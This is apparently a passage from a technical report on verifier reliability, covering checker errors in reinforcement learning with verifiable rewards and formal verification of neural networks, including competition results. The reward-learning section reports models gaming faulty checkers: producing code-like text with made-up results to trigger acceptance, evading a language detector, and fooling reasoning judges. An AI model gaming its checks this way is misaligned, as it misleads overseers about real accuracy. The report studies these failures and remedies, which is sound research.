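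A trial at a loose acceptance threshold can't show how accurate the accepted answers will be at a much stricter one. Dorner and colleagues proved that results up to any fixed number of tries are generally compatible with both perfect and zero accuracy as the number of tries grows without limit. Accuracy can fall as the threshold rises if wrong answers get the very highest scores. It can't fall if the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Even then, a trial can't show whether accuracy will stop improving or become perfect. Measuring the curve at strict thresholds takes many labelled answers because the verifier rarely accepts wrong ones there.

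In experiments on single questions, estimated ROC curves predicted accuracy closely. Across the full GSM8K arithmetic test, a small and a large Qwen3 checker gave the same accuracy with few tries but different accuracy with more. The study also compared stopping at the first answer that scores above a threshold with the common method of drawing a fixed number of answers and keeping the best. When the ROC curve is concave, stopping at the threshold does at least as well for the same average number of tries, and the two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of tries grows without bound.

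*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a single round of verdicts does predict the gain from retrying. It paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as checkers and let each solver try up to ten times. The predictions were better for ten tries than for three. These checkers gave yes-or-no verdicts, so α and β stayed fixed, and one round was enough to estimate the limit. This is consistent with the uncertainty that Dorner and colleagues describe, which arises when the developer moves to a stricter threshold than the one in the trial.

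### Checking unfinished answers

A checker can also guide a model partway through a solution. In one common kind of search, the model writes several possible next steps, the checker scores the partial solutions, and the program keeps the best few and discards the rest. This saves computation on attempts that are unlikely to work, but if the checker gives low scores to every partial solution that could lead to the right answer, the program discards them all and the search fails.

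*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports that search guided by a checker often fell behind plain sampling as the number of solutions per problem grew. The paper measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, for two models with 7 billion parameters each. On GSM8K, search guided by one type of checker beat plain sampling by over 20 percentage points with one finished solution per problem. It had fallen behind with 16 solutions, and it trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions.

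Yu and colleagues found that between 77% and 89% of the failed searches they analysed had produced at least one promising partial solution at some step and then discarded all of them. The problem was worse on difficult questions, where search should help most. For one checker, the deficit at 32 solutions grew from 3 points on the easiest level of MATH to 24 on the hardest, and to 33 when training had left out the hardest level. Two simple ways of relying less on the checker helped, though Yu and colleagues call these tests preliminary.

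False rejects do much more damage in a search guided by a checker than in plain retrying, because every later step of the search builds on what the checker kept. A model that retries from scratch can still find another correct answer after a false reject.

### How random errors affect training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

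Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that every correct answer has the same chance β of earning the reward and every wrong one the same chance α. The average reward is then the share of answers that pass, α + *pJ*, where *J* is β − α. The algorithm subtracts this average, which leaves

correct answer: β − (α + *pJ*) = (1 − *p*)*J*

wrong answer: α − (α + *pJ*) = −*pJ*

With a perfect checker, *J* is 1 and the values are 1 − *p* and −*p*. On average, random errors therefore only multiply the learning signal by *J*.

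A popular algorithm called GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. For this case, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast the share of correct answers grows in an idealised model:

growth rate of *p* = η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The constant η sets the size of each training step. Everything on the right is positive except possibly *J*, so the sign of *J* determines whether accuracy rises or falls. Accuracy rises towards 100% if *J* is positive, has no systematic trend if *J* is zero, and falls towards zero if *J* is negative, because wrong answers then receive more reward than correct ones. For the checker with an α of 0.30 and a β of 0.95, *J* is 0.65, and a model that is right half the time learns at about two thirds of the speed it would with a perfect checker.

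The formula also implies that if the model never produces a correct answer to a question, *p* stays at zero, because training has no correct answer to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning to write Python. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But *J* alone didn't determine the result. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, at a *J* of 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. With accurate rewards it scored 20.8.

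Models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a random share of questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Correct rewards still outnumbered reversed ones, giving a *J* of 0.2. At 50%, where *J* is zero, the model didn't learn.

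### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Random errors by the checker are relatively harmless because training samples many similar answers, so the errors average out. A wrong answer that passes 30% of the time receives less reward on average than a correct one that passes 95% of the time. But a wrong answer that the checker consistently accepts receives as much reward as a correct one, so training does not favor the correct answer.

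Dorner and colleagues proved a theorem about this second case. Suppose a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and a developer trains a model to pass as often as possible, with a small penalty for departing from its original behavior. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the accuracy of the model that does best on this objective approaches the survivor accuracy, which the original model would reach by retrying until it passed. For the checker in the first example, that is 44%.

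Actual training can do much worse, because it doesn't have to keep the original mix of accepted answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers, which a program can always solve correctly. The models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with an accurate checker. The researchers then planted different errors in the checker.

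In one run, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word associated with programming. The model learned to write something that looked like code, followed by a made-up result, although it could have added the word to a normal solution. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted a polite opening word instead, the model kept doing the arithmetic and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

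The checker could have looked quite good before training. Suppose 10% of the model's wrong answers contained the trigger at that point, making α 10%. If the checker accepted every correct answer, *J* would be 0.9, and retrying would raise accuracy from 20% to 71%. Training with the same checker can still reduce accuracy to almost nothing, because training can raise α.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how often the model produced the trigger before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. A common trigger that went with bad answers led to collapse. If the trigger went with good answers, accuracy usually rose and then levelled off, even when the trigger was rare at first. A rare trigger that went with bad answers tended to disappear, because the model learned to answer correctly before it learned to exploit the error.

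A checker with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. One faulty checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value. By about training step 50, nearly every answer passed and earned the same reward, so learning stalled. In another run, the checker accepted errors on only one side of the true value, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. Accuracy was lower than in the first run, especially for one of the two models, probably because the one-sided reward taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

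False rejects caused much less damage, even when they were extremely common. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. However, if a checker rejected every answer in some subject, the model couldn't get around the error and would learn nothing about that subject.

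Learned judges outside such controlled tasks have the same weakness, and some accept answers with no content. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, 5 of 10 training runs with a yes-or-no judge collapsed on mathematics problems.

### Where studies disagree

Some studies find that an imperfect checker is good enough, while others find that faulty rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of this disagreement to the kind of error. The studies that found imperfect checkers good enough mostly flipped rewards at random. One that found harm used wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

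A false accept also does less harm if the model can't learn to trigger it. In one experiment in the survey, incomplete tests for MBPP raised training rewards by about 8 points without changing accuracy on other problems. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted did not grow over 800 steps.

Even random errors can do more harm than the formula predicts. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalized departures from the original model, which can permanently hold accuracy below 100% by an amount that depends on *J*. They also left out a standard safeguard that limits the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. These details don't explain why Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, when a *J* of 0.4 should merely have slowed its learning.

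Gains from completely random rewards are harder to explain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, even though *J* is zero for random rewards and the model shouldn't improve. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the limit on update size strengthens habits that happen to work well for Qwen. Another is that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%. The question is still open, and it affects much of this research because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

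### Error rates change as the model changes

An α measured before training may not hold afterwards. Even if the model doesn't learn to exploit the checker, training makes it a stronger generator, and stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.

If a checker gives scores, part of this change is easy to fix by adjusting the threshold for acceptance, which a fixed set of unit tests doesn't have. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's errors more often, because its answers got higher scores overall. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models still accepted the larger model's errors more often, about what chance would give.

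There is less direct evidence of drift during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the model's own majority answer served as the answer key. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge, but showed no such trend under a strong one. In the survey, drift remains a hypothesis for checkers that compare answers with a trusted key, because the main evidence comes from outside training and from a checker with no key.

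### Remedies and their costs

Gupta and Joshi collected the following results. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy unless the table gives another measure. They come from different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Reported benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the learning signal for a rule checker's errors | 1.2 to 2.8 points | A small model rechecks about 10% of rejected answers |
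| Correct the learning signal for a reward model's errors | Up to 6.7 points | A labelled set for estimating α and β |
| Have a small model recheck rejected answers (TinyV) | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
| Use rules first, then a language model | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Repair the 18 worst test suites in a set | About half of the false accepts removed | An audit of 16 programs per task |
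| Repair exploitable coding tasks automatically | 9 of 11 repaired | $3.60 |
| Use a trusted checker every 10th step | Levelling off became a delay | Trusted verdicts on 10% of steps |
| Use a trusted checker every 2nd step | Collapse prevented | Trusted verdicts on 50% of steps |

The first remedy in the table uses the same algebra as the Rogan–Gladen correction for a judge's score. The average reward for an answer is α if it is wrong and α + *J* if it is correct, so replacing each reward *r* with (*r* − α)/*J* restores the averages to 0 and 1. Both corrections are unreliable when *J* is small. The reward correction must also come after GRPO has subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, because those steps would otherwise cancel it.

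Cai and colleagues also developed a version of their correction that needs only the false-reject rate, which a developer can estimate during training. With planted false rejects that depended on an answer's format, this version scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. Both versions assume that the error rates are the same for every answer. The version that needs only the false-reject rate failed on answer keys that copied the model's own mistakes, even when it had the true rates. Nobody has tested either version against false accepts that the model can learn to trigger.

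Better checkers help less than their accuracy on fixed tests suggests. One checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based library raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. But a checker that is too inaccurate makes the model worse than it was before training. In one comparison, this happened with checkers that were at most 81% accurate, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved the model.

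Retraining a judge on its known weaknesses is a more direct defence against learnable errors. In one experiment, it cut the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused. But researchers searching for new weaknesses found some that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Repairing tests takes little effort and removes an error at its source. The audit of the 18 worst suites comes from the MBPP experiment, where false accepts had inflated rewards but left accuracy unchanged, so the main benefit was probably a more accurate measure of progress. Repairs matter more when a model is exploiting a fault in the tests.

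Trusted checks worked in Egashira and colleagues' experiments even though the model usually kept producing the trigger. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker accepted everything and the model then learned only from the steps with the trusted checker. A trusted check every tenth step was enough when accuracy had only levelled off, but preventing the collapse took one every second step.

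Which answers get the trusted checks also matters. When the model's majority answer served as the answer key, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the developers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another study, the majority answer counted only if a Lean proof supported it, and the trained model scored almost as well as one trained on the true answers (35.40 against 35.56).

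A stronger learned judge isn't necessarily a trusted checker. In one study of open-ended writing, models trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality. As a result, the reasoning judges wrongly appeared to resist exploitation.

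## What does formal verification of a neural network prove?

A model in training can find answers that fool a judge because nobody can test the judge on every answer the model might write. A formal verifier deals with a whole set of inputs at once. If *f* is the network, *X* is the set of inputs and ψ is the condition that the output should satisfy, a proof establishes that

for every *x* in *X*, ψ(*f*(*x*)) is true.

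In practice, tools look for an *x* in *X* that breaks the condition (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network on it. If a tool shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

For image classifiers, the most common property is robustness. As in the earlier digit classifier example, the label must stay correct as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. *Veriphi* (2026) tests this by computing a range for each label's score over all of *X*. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no image in *X* can be misclassified. If the correct label's range overlaps another label's, the test is inconclusive, because the correct label's lowest score and the other label's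 highest score may come from different images.

The field's other standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark version in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

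Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One of them requires, roughly, that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, so there are 186 pairs of property and network to verify. These properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, while a robustness property covers only inputs close to one test image.

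An ACAS Xu proof concerns only one advisory at one moment. Showing that two aircraft never collide requires following the aircraft and the network together over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate competition for verifying networks that control a moving system, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks.

### A proof by hand

Most of these networks consist of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

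*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The property is that *y* ≤ 1.5 for every *x* between −1 and 1. It is true because this network computes the absolute value of *x*, which is at most 1 on this range.

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, works out a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Each ReLU here outputs something between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. That range is correct but too wide to show whether *y* can exceed 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same *x*.

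One remedy is to split the problem at zero. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* is between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so *y* is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the property.

Straight lines prove it without a split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. In the same way, ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the lines gives

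*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1

The *x* cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, bound each ReLU by a function of the input. Replacing each ReLU with lines above and below it is called linear relaxation.

We can choose the lower lines, since any line λ*x* with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(*x*). With a slope of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, we get *y* ≥ *x*, which only shows that *y* is at least −1. With a slope of 1/2 for both, the lines add up to 0, which is the true minimum of *y*. α-CROWN adjusts each neuron's slope to make the final bound as tight as it can.

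Bound propagation carries intervals or lines through a network layer by layer. The choice between them matters more in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear calculations inside digit classifiers with intervals, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. The wider bounds were still correct, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful. Some tools instead use zonotopes, which are shapes that record how several quantities vary together. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls them an efficient extension of interval arithmetic and notes that tools limit the detail in each shape to keep the calculation fast.

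Lines also leave gaps. At *x* = 0, the upper line for the first ReLU is at 0.5, while the ReLU outputs 0. This gap doesn't loosen the final bound in the example because *y* is highest at the ends, where the lines are exact. In a larger network, such gaps can add up until the final bound is too loose to prove a true property.

Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. The tool picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, considers the two cases separately and recomputes the bounds for each. It drops every case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. With *k* undecided neurons there could be 2ᵏ cases, but the tool can often drop a case long before splitting every neuron. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool of recent years, works on thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

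A verifier doesn't need to split a neuron whose input always stays on one side of zero, so two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program in the competition, rewrites a network to have more neurons whose input can fall on either side of zero, without changing the network's outputs. This makes the same property harder to prove.

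### Exact methods and their limits

Some tools hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers, which is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. For an input *x* between −1 and 1, let *r* be the ReLU's output and *z* a variable that must be 0 or 1, and require

*r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *x*, *r* ≤ *z*, *r* ≤ *x* + 1 − *z*

These conditions force *r* to equal *x* when *z* is 1 and to equal 0 when *z* is 0. The solver then finds that the largest *y* satisfying the conditions for both ReLUs is 1. If *z* can also be a fraction between 0 and 1, the largest *r* allowed is (*x* + 1)/2, the same line as before. Linear relaxation is therefore the exact problem with fractional values of *z* allowed, and branch and bound fixes those values to 0 or 1, a few at a time.

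SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a logical search over yes-or-no choices with a method for solving inequalities. The best-known early example for neural networks is Reluplex, from 2017, which split a ReLU into its two cases only when it had to. It took from seconds to days on the ACAS Xu problems and didn't finish some of them. NeuralSAT, a current tool, records combinations of neuron states that turn out to be impossible and skips every later case that contains one.

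No known method is fast on every ReLU network, and there is a good reason for this. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", is true. We can turn any such puzzle into a network that takes one number between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, it includes the neuron

ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

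If every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For each variable *v*, the network also computes *v* − ReLU(2*v* − 1), which is zero only when *v* is 0 or 1. A counterexample to the property "no input makes all of these quantities zero" is therefore a solution to the puzzle.

A 3-SAT puzzle can be encoded as a question about a ReLU network, so a verifier that quickly decided every property of every such network would also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which nobody knows how to do. Because a proposed counterexample is easy to check, searching for one is NP-complete, a result that Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit to the Reluplex paper. This result concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles in much this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

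Even a complete tool may run out of time. By then, branch and bound has usually ruled out counterexamples in some cases but not in others. Any open case could contain a counterexample, so a sound tool must return "unknown" even if only one case out of a million is left.

### What the best tools can prove

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. Each tool ran on a single rented machine. SobolBox, which placed seventh, samples inputs, and its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as unsound.

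The organizers presented the next results in Lisbon in July 2026, covering 13 ranked tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

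The results of a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple suggest that proofs are harder to find than counterexamples. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The second figure somewhat understates what bound propagation can do, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the images for which a simple version of it was enough.

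The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Pixels of one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
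| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixels of one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Pixels of one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each.

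VGG-16 was the largest network in both years, with more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. In 2026 the winner proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties, but each covers only limited changes to a single photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. A small change leaves most neurons on the same side of zero, so the verifier has few neurons to split into cases. The tools proved nothing about the traffic-sign classifiers, which are about a hundred times smaller than VGG-16, and found counterexamples to most of their properties. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much a proof covers or how hard it is to find.

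Tools can generally cover a large region of inputs only when the network has few input variables. In one benchmark, for instance, tools check whether a safety condition holds in every state that a control system can reach within fixed limits. The benchmark's systems have two to six state variables, and their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. For images, which have thousands of pixel values, the proofs cover only small neighborhoods of particular examples.

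Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are even harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers. They classify small photographs into ten categories with 60% and 62% accuracy, while good classifiers exceed 95% on the same task. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and trained them to resist attacks, which also tends to lower accuracy.

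The property allows each pixel to change by one brightness step out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved it for 123 of 200 images in 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark's designers had excluded images with known counterexamples, so it is poorly suited to catching a tool that gives wrong verdicts.

### How far are language models from verification?

safeNLP is the competition's only benchmark on the content of sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts it into one of two classes, such as whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To make the input set, the designers generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the lists for all of them. The proofs cover the classifier's behavior at every point in the box, but they give no guarantee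 about the language model or about a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

Several papers from 2026 study the internal components of a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied its attention heads, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. They tried to certify, or prove, that a head keeps attending to the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Earlier research had assigned two heads in the first layer the same role, detecting repeated words. At the smallest change tested, Zhang and colleagues certified one of these heads on all 60 prompts and the other on only one.

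Zhang and colleagues also produced certificates for the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They call these certificates sound, but the certificates are weaker than proofs because the calculation estimates part of the error by sampling and then doubles the estimate as a safety margin. If the true error were larger than the doubled estimate, a certificate could be wrong. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model found none.

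The changes covered are also only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified set contains no other sentence. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes. The method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%.

Researchers often explain a layer of a neural network by training a simpler network to imitate it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved bounds on how far the imitation can differ from the original layer over a set of inputs to that layer. They built each set from sample sentences, because following every possible input through the earlier layers makes the bounds too loose. They worked on single layers of five open models with up to about 2 billion parameters.

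One proposal is to verify a whole model by proving a property of each block and then showing that every output of one block falls within the inputs assumed for the next. This doesn't work yet. For one layer of GPT-2, the set of inputs the method could handle was about five times too small.

Better tools could not prove many of the properties that people might want, because those properties are false. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time, so no verifier could prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

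*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) narrows the task much further, to whether a model closes quotation marks correctly. Even for this task, what the researchers verified at GPT-2's scale was a component they had constructed, not the mechanism the original model had learned. BEAVER, a tool that *Veriphi* describes briefly, instead explores the texts a model could generate and checks them against rules that, once broken, stay broken however the text continues.

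Frontier models are far beyond this scale. Large open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2 small, and read prompts of many thousands of words. Memory alone is a serious obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one hidden layer whose weights took up about 4 gigabytes, and computing bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each. With branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for individual neurons became a bigger memory problem than the weights.

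These papers also don't try to prove the properties that matter most for such models. A proof needs a property stated as a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and there is no agreed way to state "never help a user build a weapon" in that form.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to make it easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a classifier's error on each example. Certified training first computes bounds on the scores for all images within ε of the example. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error that would result if the correct label had the lowest score within those bounds and every other label had the highest. Networks trained this way tend to have bounds tight enough for a proof.

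This is also training against a checker, but with a sound method the network can't learn to cause false accepts. If the bounds prove a property, it holds however the network came to satisfy it. The drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained by a leading method, using 10,000 test images per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
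|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is the same ten-category task that the vision transformers perform, and good classifiers reach 95% accuracy or more on it. Networks with certified training score at least 10 points lower when trained for changes of two brightness steps, and almost 40 points lower when trained for changes of eight. The network trained for eight steps has a proof for only about one image in three. Training for larger changes makes the classifier less accurate and leaves fewer images with a proof.

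The wide network classified more images correctly than the standard one, but the verifier proved fewer properties for it, partly because the verifier timed out more than twice as often. If every property that timed out were true, the wide network's proved share would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but finding out would require a faster verifier or more computing time.

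## Does the proof hold for the network as it runs?

Even after a verifier reports a proof, the network may still break the property in use, for one of two reasons. The verifier may have a bug, so that its claim is false even for the mathematical network, the function on exact real numbers that it analyses. Or the claim may hold for the mathematical network but not for the deployed network, the program that runs on a real machine and rounds its results.

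### Bugs in the verifier

A sound method never makes a false accept, but the program that implements it may have bugs. Results from the annual competition give some idea of how common these bugs are.

The organizers can replay a counterexample but not a proof, because a tool that claims a proof only has to report that no counterexample exists. The right answer to most problems is also unknown, so when tools disagree, Kaulen and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a counterexample. If the counterexample works, every tool that claimed a proof was wrong. The penalty is 150 points and the reward is 10, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. But a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample.

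Two benchmarks make false proofs easier to spot. SAT ReLU consists of 3-SAT puzzles turned into networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the organizers know the right answers in advance. In the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, all 50 properties are false, so any claimed proof is an error, but the designers made the counterexamples hard for the usual search methods to find.

In 2025, three tools answered all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly, while SobolBox, which only samples inputs, got 10 right and 33 wrong. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 false properties. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA, another ranked tool, 18, so their false-accept rates on this benchmark were 24% and 36%. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, which may have helped its tool. A tool that accepts none of 50 false properties could still have a false-accept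 rate of up to about 6%, by the same calculation as for a learned checker.

Those 30 false proofs earned points in the official scoring. Kaulen and colleagues had found that a counterexample can break a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines round differently. In the official scoring, a counterexample counted only if it worked exactly on the organizers' machine. Under a second scoring, with a tolerance of one millionth, all 30 proofs counted as errors. The organizers knew that every property in the benchmark was false but didn't use this in the scoring, a choice they plan to reconsider.

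The table shows how many wrong results each tool gave in the main track. The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

| Tool | 2025, exact scoring | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
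| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The exact counts for 2025 are too low. On the sentence classifiers in safeNLP, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties, so at most 433 are true, yet SobolBox was credited with proving 795. The counts with a tolerance may be slightly too high, because loosening a property can make a true one false. That could explain PyRAT's two errors. NNV's 19 errors all came from one set of image classifiers, possibly because one of its methods guarantees results only with a stated probability.

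Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the specified set. The organizers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts against every tool that claimed a proof. If the output breaks it only with a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools lose nothing. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their own computation also involves rounding, so different software could change the verdict on a borderline case.

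Agate had 955 errors, but its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so many of them are probably not false proofs. The three top-ranked tools together gave 8,951 right results and one wrong one. One of the three, Vibecheck, was built with Claude Code and had no detected errors. These counts leave out any false proof that no other tool refuted.

Verifiers that rely on general-purpose optimization software can also inherit its rounding errors. Szász and colleagues ran several verifiers on a network that other researchers had designed in 2021 to expose such errors. Three of the eight configurations that produced a result gave a false proof, and all three used optimization in some form.

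### Why the order of a sum matters

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about exact arithmetic, which computers rarely use for neural networks. They store numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the common 64-bit version, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. Just above that it can represent only every second one, so a computer has to round 2⁵³ + 1. If it always rounds down, then

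(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

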